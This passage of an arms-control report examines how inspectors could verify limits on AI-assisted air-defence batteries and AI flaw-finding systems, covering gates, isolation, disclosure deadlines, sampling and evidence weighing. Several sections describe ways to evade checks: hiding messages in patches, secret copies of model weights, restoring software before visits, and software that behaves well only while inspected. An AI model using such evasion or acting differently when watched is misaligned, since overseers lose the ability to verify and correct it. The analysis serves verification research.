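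The foundation released emergency patches on 21 October. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies had by then seen attempts to exploit the flaws. Kerner (2026) wrote in *PHP2Shell explained* that the flaws set off mass patching worldwide, though Irei (2026) later asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Whittaker judged that website owners had largely averted a wave of mass hacking.

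The case shows why a defender cannot easily give up the second step of repair. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP's small group of maintainers had known about the problem for two years. They acted only after someone proved that it was dangerous, but that proof was also a method for breaking into most of the web. Until the patches came out, the work was defensive only because the researchers had decided to report it.

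Finding flaws on a large scale may still help defenders more than attackers. In early November the head of the NCSC said that the Linux project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It said the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, so known measures could have protected the affected systems.

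### Letting in only the host's own code

Since inspectors cannot certify that a good repair system is unable to attack, they could check how the host uses it. The host could make four promises: the system receives only the host's own code, it releases only patches, it has no outside connection, and the host fixes or discloses every flaw within a set time.

To check the first promise, inspectors would look at what enters the system. A small gate computer, similar to the battery's checkpoint, would compare the hash of each incoming file with a list of hashes of the host's programs and reject any file that doesn't match. The inspectors would examine the gate, the list and the log of accepted files.

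The host could cheat by putting the rival's software on the list under another name, because a hash does not reveal what a file contains. The rival could supply hashes of its own programs for comparison, but the host could change one character in each file and none of the hashes would match. A neutral expert would have to read at least a sample of the files.

An honest host has a harder problem, because others also use much of its code. Suppose a battery's control computer holds 3 million lines of code. The host wrote 200,000 of them and took the rest from Linux and other public projects. If the system is allowed to examine all of the code, about 93% of what it examines could also be running on the rival's computers. If it is allowed to examine only the host's 200,000 lines, it will miss flaws in the operating system that an intruder could also use.

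The gate also cannot remove what the model learned in training. A model trained on public code may know a lot about Linux before it receives any file.

### Letting out only patches

A second gate could let through only source code changes in an agreed format. The triggering inputs would stay inside, and the system would erase them after testing each patch. Inspectors would check the outgoing log to confirm that every item was a working repair to a listed program.

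But a patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes to anyone who compares the old code with the new. If the host patches its own copy of Linux and tells nobody, its hackers know where every other copy is weak, even though the system has released only patches.

A patch can also carry a hidden message, such as an input that triggers a flaw. One team in DARPA's contest scored with a patch of more than 300 lines. At 40 characters a line, that is over 12,000 characters, and such an input may need only a few hundred. The gate could make hiding a message harder, but not impossible, by removing comments, renaming variables and reformatting the code.

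The rule also makes it harder for honest hosts to check their patches. Programmers normally keep the triggering input so that they can test later versions for the same flaw, and reviewers use it to judge whether a patch fixes the real cause. Many wrong patches passed the automatic checks in Zhang and colleagues' study, so a host that erased its triggering inputs would probably install more bad repairs. The parties could let human reviewers work inside the sealed room, but the reviewers would leave knowing the flaws.

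### Cutting the outside connection

Isolation is the easiest of the four promises to inspect. Inspectors can trace the cables, look for radio transmitters, seal unused sockets and watch the two gates. Isolation would stop the system from attacking anything by itself, whether on the host's orders or because the model malfunctioned.

DARPA's contest offers a partial precedent. Each team's system ran on an isolated network that could reach only the contest's interface, the files needed to build programs, and the language models, which ran on other computers. In arms control, the host would have to run the model inside the isolated network, so it would need either its own model or one whose weights anyone can download.

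However, sealing the room would not prevent the host from keeping a second copy of the weights in another building and connecting that copy to the internet. Inspectors at the first building would find nothing wrong. Attestation would confirm which model the declared computer was running, but not whether other copies existed.

Accounting for AI chips might expose a secret training run, but it would not expose this. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, the $168 median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run would cover 56 chip-hours, less than 0.001% of the monthly capacity of the 10,000-chip data centre in the earlier example.

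The host may not even need a copy of its own model to carry out attacks. The NCSC attributes the recent rise in attacks partly to attackers combining software designed for testing defences with "cheap, capable open models" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AISI found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks in 2025 and that the gap later narrowed, though it cautioned that they might not match the most recent advances. If a downloadable model can do most of what the declared system can, isolating the declared system does very little to prevent attacks.

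### Setting a deadline for flaws

The fourth promise deals with flaws directly, whichever computer found them. The host would have a set number of days to report each flaw in shared software to the software's maintainers, and to fix each flaw in its own software. Inspectors would rely on a sealed log like the battery's launch records, except that the host would open each record once a patch was out.

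The deadline for reporting flaws determines how many the host may legally keep to itself. If the system finds ten a week in shared software, the host can hold almost 130 at any time under a 90-day deadline, which is common among security researchers, but only ten under a seven-day deadline. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in took less than a day, so even seven days leaves time to use a flaw before reporting it.

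Shorter deadlines also put pressure on the maintainers, who are often volunteers. If they cannot fix a flaw in a week, publishing it exposes everyone who runs the program to attack. The parties would therefore need separate deadlines for reporting a flaw privately to the maintainers and for publishing it.

A commitment to disclose flaws has to specify who receives the report. Since 2021 China has required technology companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours, which gives the government early knowledge of them. Published US rules allow agencies to keep some flaws secret for intelligence or military use. Each government could claim to have a disclosure policy, but neither policy would satisfy the other side.

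Applying the deadline only to flaws that someone has shown to be exploitable would leave another loophole. The 2024 PHP bugs would not have counted until 2026, and a host could withhold its best discoveries by labelling them "probably harmless". But if the deadline applies to every suspected flaw, maintainers will receive thousands of reports about bugs that do not matter.

Inspectors could test whether the log is complete by planting flaws, as DARPA did. Suppose they hide 20 in the host's code and the system finds 86% of flaws, the combined rate of DARPA's seven finalists. The log would be missing about three of the 20 if the host reported everything the system found, and about six if it concealed a fifth of the findings at random. If inspectors treated six or more missing flaws as a sign of concealment, they would wrongly suspect an honest host about 5% of the time and fail to detect the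 dishonest one almost 40% of the time. A host would be even harder to catch if it concealed only the few flaws that would open the rival's most important systems.

Even so, the deadline has one advantage over the other three promises. Once everyone has patched a flaw, it loses most of its value to an attacker, even if the host kept a copy of the input that triggers it. A host that reports promptly therefore gives up some of its ability to attack with each report, and its rival can see the patches arrive.

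### Code that is defensive by construction

Some kinds of hardening do not involve searching for flaws. Programmers can write new code in a memory-safe language, which rules out a large class of flaws by preventing a program from reading or changing memory it should not touch. Formal verification, as used on the seL4 operating system kernel, can rule out more by proving mathematically that the code meets its specification.

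Advocates could argue that such work avoids the problem altogether. A proof that the battery's checkpoint never approves a launch at a truck would not help anyone break into another computer, so the host can give its rival's experts both the code and the proof to check. On this view, no other form of cyber defence allows as much openness at so little risk.

The argument holds for the finished code but not for the tools that produce it. When a proof fails, the point of failure often shows where the program is wrong, which is how the seL4 team found most of the bugs in its own kernel. The same tools would search for flaws if aimed at somebody else's program. The AI systems that now write such proofs, like the Claude agents that verified xv6, are general-purpose and can also find bugs.

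Neither memory-safe languages nor formal verification makes software invulnerable. Java is memory-safe, yet 12 of the 18 real flaws that DARPA first reported were in Java programs. Some of the flaws planted in Java programs made them run forever, which memory safety does not prevent. Formal verification covers more kinds of mistake but is hard to apply to large programs. The seL4 proof has 48 lines for every line of code. At that ratio, Wireshark, a network tool with 4.9 million lines that DARPA used in its contest, would need about 235 million lines of proof. AI could write much of that proof, but people would still have to decide what the program is supposed to do.

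For the battery, the host could therefore make promises about the code without claiming that the AI that wrote it is defensive. It would promise that the checkpoint is formally verified and that the programs handling outside data are in a memory-safe language, and inspectors could confirm both from the code. The AI could still be used as a weapon, but inspectors would not need access to it, and the host could use any model.

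The rival might still object that better defences make the host bolder. Jervis's comparison with a bulletproof vest applies here, because a state whose power grid and air defences can resist intruders has less to fear from retaliation if it breaks into another state's. The host could respond by publishing its verified code for anyone to use, including the rival. Unlike interceptors, code can be shared without the host giving any of it up.

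## Inspecting on site without exposing the defence

Inspectors have to visit the batteries because a host can publish its checkpoint's code but not its radar or its stock of interceptors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to monitor AI hardware, calls physical inspection the most straightforward method of verification and says states could use it now. However, visits take a lot of labour and leave gaps between them.

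### A visit from notice to report

The process starts months earlier, when the host declares the position of all 50 batteries, the serial number of every interceptor, launcher and control computer, and the hashes of the approved software. New START worked similarly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, and that Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory. With serial numbers, inspectors can prove a violation by finding one interceptor with an unlisted number, without counting the whole stock.

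Suppose inspectors announce a visit 12 hours before they land, but wait until they have landed to name the three batteries they want to see. From then on, no truck may leave those sites unchecked, and the batteries' control computers must immediately send fresh attestations of their software. The host drives the team to the first battery within six hours.

The host then applies managed access, the rules that let it cover or withhold whatever is irrelevant to the claim. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed such rules. Its verification annex (*Annex on Implementation and Verification*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) lets a host remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and turn off data displays. If the host covers something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show in another way that the object does not violate the convention, for example by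 lifting part of the shroud or letting inspectors look in from the doorway.

The computer is the main thing to inspect at the battery, whereas it is usually a minor concern at a chemical plant, so the parties would need their own list of what the crew may cover. The crew might be allowed to cover the radar's frequency settings, the day's orders and the map of neighbouring units, but not the control computer's case, the checkpoint or any cable between them.

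Most of the measuring needs only simple tools. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists a neutron detector, a measuring tape, a lamp and a calculator among the equipment for inspectors under START, the 1991 treaty that preceded New START. At the battery, the team measures the launcher tubes, checks serial numbers and opens the canisters it has picked, one at a time so that the battery can still fire. Similarly, under the *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol*, inspectors looked into a container and measured what was inside, and could use further procedures if that did not identify the object.

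Before leaving, the team seals the computer's case, the unused sockets and the hatch over the checkpoint. A seal can be as simple as a lump of clear resin mixed with glitter, because nobody can reproduce the random pattern that the inspectors photograph. A broken seal shows that someone opened the case, but not what they did inside. Crews will sometimes have to break a seal to make a repair, so the host would report each break and the next inspection team would start with that battery.

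Both sides sign a report that states facts without giving a verdict. It might state, for example, that a fibre-optic cable enters the control cabin but is missing from the declared diagram. The host adds its explanation and has perhaps 14 days to show where the cable goes. If the inspectors' government is still not satisfied, it takes the matter to a joint commission. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, a critique of the later treaty, notes that START had a commission where either side could raise concerns.

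### What inspectors can find by hand

An inspector who takes off a panel may find an undeclared computer or radio transmitter that attestation would not reveal. Fresh scratches on an interceptor's nose may show that someone has removed the seeker. Spare truck mountings next to launchers that are supposed to be bolted down would give inspectors reason to ask whether the launchers are meant to be moved.

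Inspectors can also test the whole battery with its real wiring. They could ask the host to connect a lamp in place of an interceptor's igniter, then have the crew order a launch at a truck driving across a field 5 km away. The lamp should stay dark. It should light when the crew repeats the order for a drone flying over the same field, which shows that the circuit was working all along. The host could choose a large, slow drone so that the test reveals little about how well the radar detects small ones.

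A test like this shows only how the software behaves on the day, and the software could detect the visit and behave well until it ends. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposed four-level scale for AI audits. The top level is meant to detect active deception by combining short-notice visits, hardware attestation, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring. The researchers who proposed the scale consider its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

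### How many to check

No team can take apart 1,200 interceptors, so inspectors have to sample. If 60 are altered, the chance that the first one picked is sound is 1,140 in 1,200. The chance that the second is sound as well is 1,139 in 1,199, and so on. Multiplying 58 such fractions gives a chance of slightly under 5% that all 58 are sound, so a random sample of that size will include at least one altered interceptor about 95% of the time.

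| Stock | Altered | Checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 interceptors | 60 | 58 | About 95% |
| 1,200 interceptors | 6 | 58 | About 26% |
| 1,200 interceptors | 6 | 470 | About 95% |
| 50 control computers | 5 | 10 | About 69% |
| 50 control computers | 5 | 22 | About 95% |
| 50 control computers | 1 | 10 | 20% |

Sampling is therefore good at exposing large-scale cheating but poor at finding a handful of altered units. Repeated visits help. If the host leaves five altered computers in place, a second visit with a fresh sample of ten raises the chance of finding one from 69% to about 90%.

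The sample also has to be spread across many batteries. The 58 interceptors, drawn at random from the whole stock, would come from around 35 different batteries. By comparison, New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. If the inspectors instead checked nearly every interceptor at just three batteries, a host could put 20 altered interceptors in each of three batteries and none in the other 47. The inspectors would have only about a 17% chance of visiting at least one of the batteries with altered interceptors.

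All these figures assume that inspectors recognise an altered unit when they examine it. If they recognise only half of the altered units they examine, the 95% in the first row falls to about 77%. If the alteration is a few lines of code in the seeker and inspectors check only weights and dimensions, the chance of detection is zero however many units they examine.

The figures also hold only if the host does not restore the altered units before the team arrives. Even for a declared site, the chemical weapons rules for surprise visits allow 12 hours' notice, 24 hours to bring the team to the site and three hours for a briefing. In those 39 hours, technicians could reload the approved model on all 50 computers. Restoring hardware takes longer. If a crew needs eight hours to refit an interceptor's original seeker, it could restore only four interceptors in that time. Sampling therefore works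 best for physical changes. For software, the inspectors would depend on the attestation sent as soon as they name the site and on the chip's permanent record of the models it has loaded.

### Why the host will limit access

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because inspectors inevitably see more than they came to check. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why agreements are rare, since a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. For an agreement to work, monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

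In a simplified form that ignores the discount on future payoffs, their first condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the agreement saves the two sides, and so the most a cheater can lose by ending it. *G* is what a cheater gains by arming successfully instead of being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying to arm.

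With invented values of 20 for *S*, 100 for *G* and 2 for *k*, monitors must detect at least a third of the secret efforts that have not yet succeeded if each effort has a 10% chance of success. If the chance is 20%, they must detect nearly 88%. If the host can safely allow only enough access to detect 60%, an agreement is possible only in the first case. Limits on software are likely to resemble the second case, because a conversion that needs only a new file can succeed quickly.

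Coe and Vaynman support the argument with historical cases, drawing partly on confidential government records. In the 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its armed forces partly because they would reveal how little it had in store, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s Iraq obstructed visits mainly to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that protected him. The CIA had penetrated the UN inspection teams and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. In the INF Treaty talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides agreed to the treaty after settling on narrower inspections.

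They assume in their model that unlimited access would make detection certain, which is plausible for a missile factory. But an inspector with full access to the battery could not use a large AI model's weights to work out everything it can do, so for software the first condition may fail even when the host hides nothing.

At the example battery, almost every check has some value to the inspectors' own air force.

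| What the inspectors confirm | What their air force learns |
|---|---|
| No interceptor reaches beyond 15 km | How far away its bombers are safe |
| The motor's thrust | How quickly the interceptor accelerates, and which manoeuvres might escape it |
| The seeker does not respond to trucks | Which heat or radar signatures it ignores |
| The battery holds 24 interceptors | How many cheap drones would exhaust it |
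| The radar cannot see below the horizon | How low to fly |

The host reveals the first of these facts when it signs the draft claim, and a rival could work out the last from photographs and geometry. Revealing the thrust and the seeker's response would be more damaging, because the rival would struggle to measure them any other way. Daley adds that better AI analysis helps a government detect cheating but also lets it infer more from incidental observations. Photographs and readings from a dozen visits might therefore reveal something about the battery that no inspector noticed at the time.

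### Getting an answer without the details

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows inspectors only a yes or a no. Such a device could check the interceptor's speed without disclosing its thrust or weight. The speed a rocket gains cannot exceed the total push of its motor, in newton-seconds, divided by its weight in kilograms once the fuel is gone. If the agreement caps the total push at 70,000 newton-seconds and sets a minimum empty weight of 100 kg, any interceptor within both limits has a top speed of at most 700 metres per second.

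The host would fire the motor of a randomly chosen interceptor on a test stand, where a sealed device lights a green lamp if the total impulse stays within the limit. The inspectors would then put the burnt-out interceptor on a balance opposite a 100 kg weight and watch which side sinks. They would learn whether the interceptor complies without learning its exact impulse or mass.

Both sides can trust the balance, but the lamp is harder to trust. The host could wire it to turn green every time, and the inspectors could hide a recorder inside. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues note in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) that electronic barriers for warheads carry both risks, and that building a trusted one has so far been difficult. The host could supply ten identical devices and let the inspectors pick one at random to use and take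 the other nine apart at home. That would expose a crude trick, but perhaps not one hidden inside a chip.

The parties would also have to fix the limit in advance. If inspectors could set a new limit for each test, they could use ten yes-or-no answers to narrow an interceptor's reach from a range of 0 to 15 km to within about 15 metres.

A neutral test site can check secret features that no simple device can, such as how the seeker responds to different targets. Engineers from a third country would test a few interceptors chosen by the inspectors and report only whether each one complied. Coe and Vaynman accept that a neutral monitor could in principle remove the tradeoff. In practice, the inspecting side may doubt that the monitor would report a violation, and the inspected side may fear that spies will infiltrate it, as they did the UN teams in Iraq.

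For software, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run computations on private data. The host would submit its model, and the rival would submit its test scenarios, including the radar echo of its newest missile. Only the agreed result would come out. This suits the battery well because both sides have secrets to protect. Both would still need to trust the hardware, but they could build it at one permanent site, away from any weapon.

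### Comparing objects without seeing them

Philippe and colleagues avoided electronic detectors altogether. Their method shows whether two hidden objects are the same without recording what either looks like. It uses detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, and it works in four steps:

1. The parties agree on a total for each detector, about 1,200 bubbles, which is the number that would form with no object in the way.
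2. In private, the host adds bubbles to each detector to make up for what the genuine object blocks. If the object lets through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles at one spot, the host puts in 500 beforehand.
3. The inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes behind which object.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through the objects, and both sides count the bubbles.

Every detector behind a matching object ends up with about 1,200 bubbles. The inspectors could have predicted that count, so they learn nothing about the design from it. An object that lets through enough to produce 850 bubbles at the same spot would give a count of 1,350. That difference of 150 would stand out, because chance alone usually shifts the count by about 35.

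The random choice in the third step prevents the host from ensuring that a fake is paired with detectors prepared to suit it. Suppose nine of ten objects are fake and the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time. The host has a one-in-ten chance that every object gets the detectors prepared for it, in which case it escapes detection. Otherwise, it escapes only if the test misses the mismatch. Its total chance of escaping is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. Repeating the test lowers this chance.

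Philippe and colleagues tried this on 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a cover. The test clearly detected a reversed arrangement, an added steel cube and a missing one. When they replaced one steel cube with aluminium, the signal was weaker, and they recommended a stricter criterion or more tests. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment with slower neutrons, which can also distinguish isotopes (different forms of the same element). The host places a secret filter in the beam, so inspectors measure only the filter and the object together. According to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, researchers have still not fully formulated an optimal procedure for real warheads after decades of trying.

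Comparing objects proves only that they are the same, so inspectors need at least one that they know to be genuine. This is a serious obstacle with warheads, because no host will let a rival's experts take one apart. Interceptors are cheaper and less secret. The inspectors could pick 58, confirm by comparison that they are all alike, and send any one of them to the neutral site for destructive testing, so the host would lose one interceptor instead of 58.

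The method could reveal a larger motor or a different warhead, but it was tested on 2-inch cubes and would probably miss a replaced chip. A balance and a test stand are also much cheaper ways to measure weight and thrust.

### Systems the host has not declared

All 50 batteries could pass every check while the host kept a 51st in a warehouse. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this kind of problem by allowing challenge inspections. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, any member can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect a suspected site in another member state, whether or not that state has declared the site.

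The timetable suits heavy equipment better than software. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It then has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the site and may dispute the site's boundary for another 72. Access can therefore begin as late as 108 hours after landing, or five days after the notice. Meanwhile, the host must record the vehicles that leave, and once the inspectors arrive they may check departing trucks, but they may not search people or private cars. Someone could therefore carry a model out in a pocket, though it would be hard to remove a launcher unnoticed.

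The OPCW had never carried out a challenge inspection as of 2021, according to a source that Baker and colleagues cite. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, says the OPCW has successfully managed a range of compliance problems by other means, including informal clarification and technical assistance.

In the current test case, the OPCW's Executive Council is examining allegations that the Sudanese army used chlorine and other chemical weapons in the civil war that began in 2023, according to Matiashe (2026), in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan*. According to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the OPCW's head said on 23 November that some members had asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX and that the OPCW had offered technical help. Article IX also provides for challenge inspections, but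 those members chose the milder procedure.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari suggest that one reason for the lack of challenge inspections is that states do not request them when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that unusual patterns of computing should trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This might work for large training runs, but it would not reveal a hidden battery, whose model could run on a single chip.

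The right to inspect any site is of little use without some idea of where to look. Suppose the host has 2,000 military buildings that could hide a battery, and the rival may make ten challenge inspections a year. If the rival chooses buildings at random, it has a 0.5% chance of finding the right one in a year. If intelligence narrows the list to 20, the chance rises to 50%. Getting such intelligence can depend on luck. Coe and Vaynman recount that Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

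Inspectors could also watch the factory where the host makes its interceptors. For thirteen years under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A similar post could not track software, which doesn't have to leave through a factory gate, but it could record each new interceptor as it came out. That would make a secret stock hard to build up unless the host had a second factory.

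Scher and Thiergart think that inspections of military factories could be ready within two to four years. They expect the main barriers to be a lack of political will and the loss of privacy. They also think monitoring may be unreliable for novel weapons, because inspectors cannot be sure what to look for.

### Who would do the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who work with Uppsala University's database of arms-control agreements, studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two states relied on the parties to inspect each other in 95% of cases and on an international organisation's inspectors in 5%. Treaties with many members relied on an international organisation's inspectors in 47% of cases. International organisations also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras, eight to nine times as often.

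The agreement on the example batteries has two parties, who, going by this record, would probably inspect each other. Each government could send its own weapons engineers, which makes it easier to find inspectors who understand missiles. But those engineers are also the people best able to use what they see to plan an attack. The chemical weapons treaty guards against this by barring nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from a challenge inspection team. The two parties could use a similar rule for the most revealing tests and let their own engineers do the counting and measuring.

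A neutral organisation would have trouble hiring AI specialists. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying twenty engineers $500,000 each would take up 11% of the OPCW's annual budget of €83 million (about $91 million), and paying them $3 million each would take up about two-thirds. The OPCW also loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years.

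Inspecting the battery would require fewer such people than verifying a treaty on advanced AI. Most of the work on site is measuring, weighing and tracing cables, and checking a small model that sorts radar tracks does not require an engineer from a leading AI company. A handful of specialists at the neutral test site might be enough. Experienced inspectors may be harder to find. Wan and colleagues counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, so fewer people have had the chance to learn the job.

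A lack of funding can also limit inspectors' access, even if neither party refuses it. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share. The OPCW warned that it might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. If the two parties paid for a neutral inspectorate year by year, either could stop the visits by withholding its contribution. They could avoid this by depositing several years' costs in advance.

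## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

After inspectors report their measurements, hashes and any anomalies, such as an unexplained cable, their government has to decide whether it can rely on the agreement. It cannot wait for certainty because, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), no agreement is 100% verifiable.

### Detecting a violation in time

The best-known standard comes from Paul Nitze, an American negotiator who testified at the Senate's hearings on the INF Treaty. He called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side its benefit.

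This standard tolerates small violations. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, calls the Krasnoyarsk radar a clear violation but not militarily significant, because it would not have helped shoot down American missiles. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate danger.

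A government can apply Nitze's standard by comparing the breakout time, which is how long the host needs to convert its systems, with how long the rival needs to detect the change, confirm it and respond. Suppose the example host's rival needs 14 days to confirm and respond.

| Change by the host | Breakout time | Longest time to detect it | Detection plus response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load a model retrained to find trucks | 3 hours | 30 days, from the chips' monthly records | 44 days: too late |
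| Alter all 1,200 interceptors to fire without the checkpoint's code | 8 days | 30 days, from monthly visits | 44 days: too late |
| Build and fit new warheads or longer-range motors | 9 months | 4 months, from a post at the factory | About 4½ months: in time |

The eight-day estimate is based on a crew at each battery working around the clock and spending eight hours on each of its 24 interceptors. Engineers could make each alteration take longer by building the lock deep into the motor. If each took three days, the whole job would take 72 days and the rival would have time to respond. The nine-month estimate is for a host that has already designed the new parts but has no hidden stock of them.

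Faster monitoring cannot solve the problem for software. Even if the rival learned of a new model the moment the host loaded it, the conversion would take three hours and the rival's response would take 14 days.

The software limits can meet Nitze's standard only if the host would gain little by breaking them. The host might retrain a model so that a battery can pick out trucks, but the limits on the battery's reach and location would still keep it from hitting trucks across the border. Sharing target data is more worrying because it would be hard to detect and useful in an attack. The battery's radar may be able to track high-flying aircraft far beyond the border, and a technician could connect it to a long-range missile unit in an afternoon.

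Governments sometimes decide that even a serious violation does not justify abandoning an agreement. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23s, a type of missile that the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. The United States had not known until then that the Soviet Union had given 72 of them to three allies. It concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty. But by May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 other missiles under the treaty, and the US administration told the Senate that it should not delay the next treaty, START, over the SS-23s.

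### How far an inspection should change a government's mind

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the host is cheating. An inspection would catch a cheat 60% of the time and would wrongly accuse an honest host 5% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the results would be:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host is cheating | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Host is honest | 40 | 760 | 800 |

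Of the 840 clean results, 80 come from cheats, so a clean result lowers the chance of cheating from 20% to about 9.5%. Of the 160 alarms, 120 come from cheats, so an alarm raises the chance from 20% to 75%.

The government's next step should depend on how bad each mistake would be. If it thinks staying in an agreement with a cheat is four times as bad as ending one with an honest partner, it should leave once the chance of cheating exceeds 20%. It would be undecided before this inspection, but would stay after a clean result and leave after an alarm.

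But one alarm in four would still be false, so it makes sense to send a second team first. If the second inspection is independent of the first, another alarm raises the chance of cheating to about 97%. A clean result lowers it only to about 56%, so the two governments would probably keep arguing. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) recommend a similar sequence for AI, with continuous monitoring as the main layer and on-site inspection of anything unusual.

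The starting figure of 20% is a judgement based on intelligence and the host's past conduct. It can matter more than the inspection, so two honest analysts can read the same inspection report and recommend opposite policies. For example, after the same alarm, a government that initially put the chance of cheating at 2% should raise it to about 20%, while one that started at 50% should raise it to about 92%.

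People also weigh evidence less fairly than the arithmetic assumes. Allan Krass, who wrote a book on verification at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in the 1980s, warned that states and individuals tend to use evidence to reinforce their existing attitudes. A government that does this and already distrusts the host will treat a clean result as proof that the host is good at hiding things.

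### Checks that fail together

Harack and colleagues give an example of how two imperfect checks can make a strong system, provided the checks are independent. If a cheat has a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading the other, its chance of evading both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%.

Several of the battery's software checks are not independent of each other. The attestation, the record of loaded models and the signature on each launch proposal all rely on a private key inside the same chip. Suppose each check has a 20% chance of failing by itself. If these failures were independent, a cheating host would evade all three checks less than 1% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance that the host has extracted the key, which would defeat all three, its chance of evading them rises to about 11%. Adding a fourth check that uses the same key would hardly change that figure.

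A tape measure, a balance and a satellite photograph do not depend on the chip, so they add more assurance than another digital signature would. Harack and colleagues also suggest pairing a check with one that covers its weakness, for example by watching a chip from the factory to its installation so that nobody can tamper with it on the way.

Repeated inspections can share a weakness too. Two independent clean results would lower the 20% suspicion to about 4%. But if inspectors miss 40% of cheating states because those states restore the approved software before every visit, no number of clean visits would lower the suspicion below about 9.5%.

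False alarms can also share a cause, as in a dispute over Soviet nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from their shock waves. The rock under the American test site in Nevada weakens these waves more than the rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, so analysts had to correct for the difference. According to Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, the correction they used in 1987 was much too small, which made Soviet tests look larger than they were.

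The American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. President Reagan broke the tie by accusing it of a "likely" violation. In 1988 American scientists measured an explosion at Semipalatinsk on site, and in 1990 President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge. Because every estimate used the same correction, many suspicious readings were little better evidence than one. Hafemeister believes politics also played a part, because the accusation eased pressure on Washington to accept a complete test ban.

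More checks also mean more false alarms. If inspectors run five independent checks and each wrongly flags an honest host 5% of the time, about 23% of inspections of honest hosts will produce at least one false alarm. The parties would need to agree beforehand which alarms justify a second visit and which justify leaving the agreement.

### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 dispute over how many yearly inspections a complete nuclear test ban would need shows that such numbers may have little scientific basis. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the American figure of 20 to a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. Both it and TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* record that the United States then reduced its demand in stages.

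| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 a year | 3 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | None, if the treaty left out underground tests | None |

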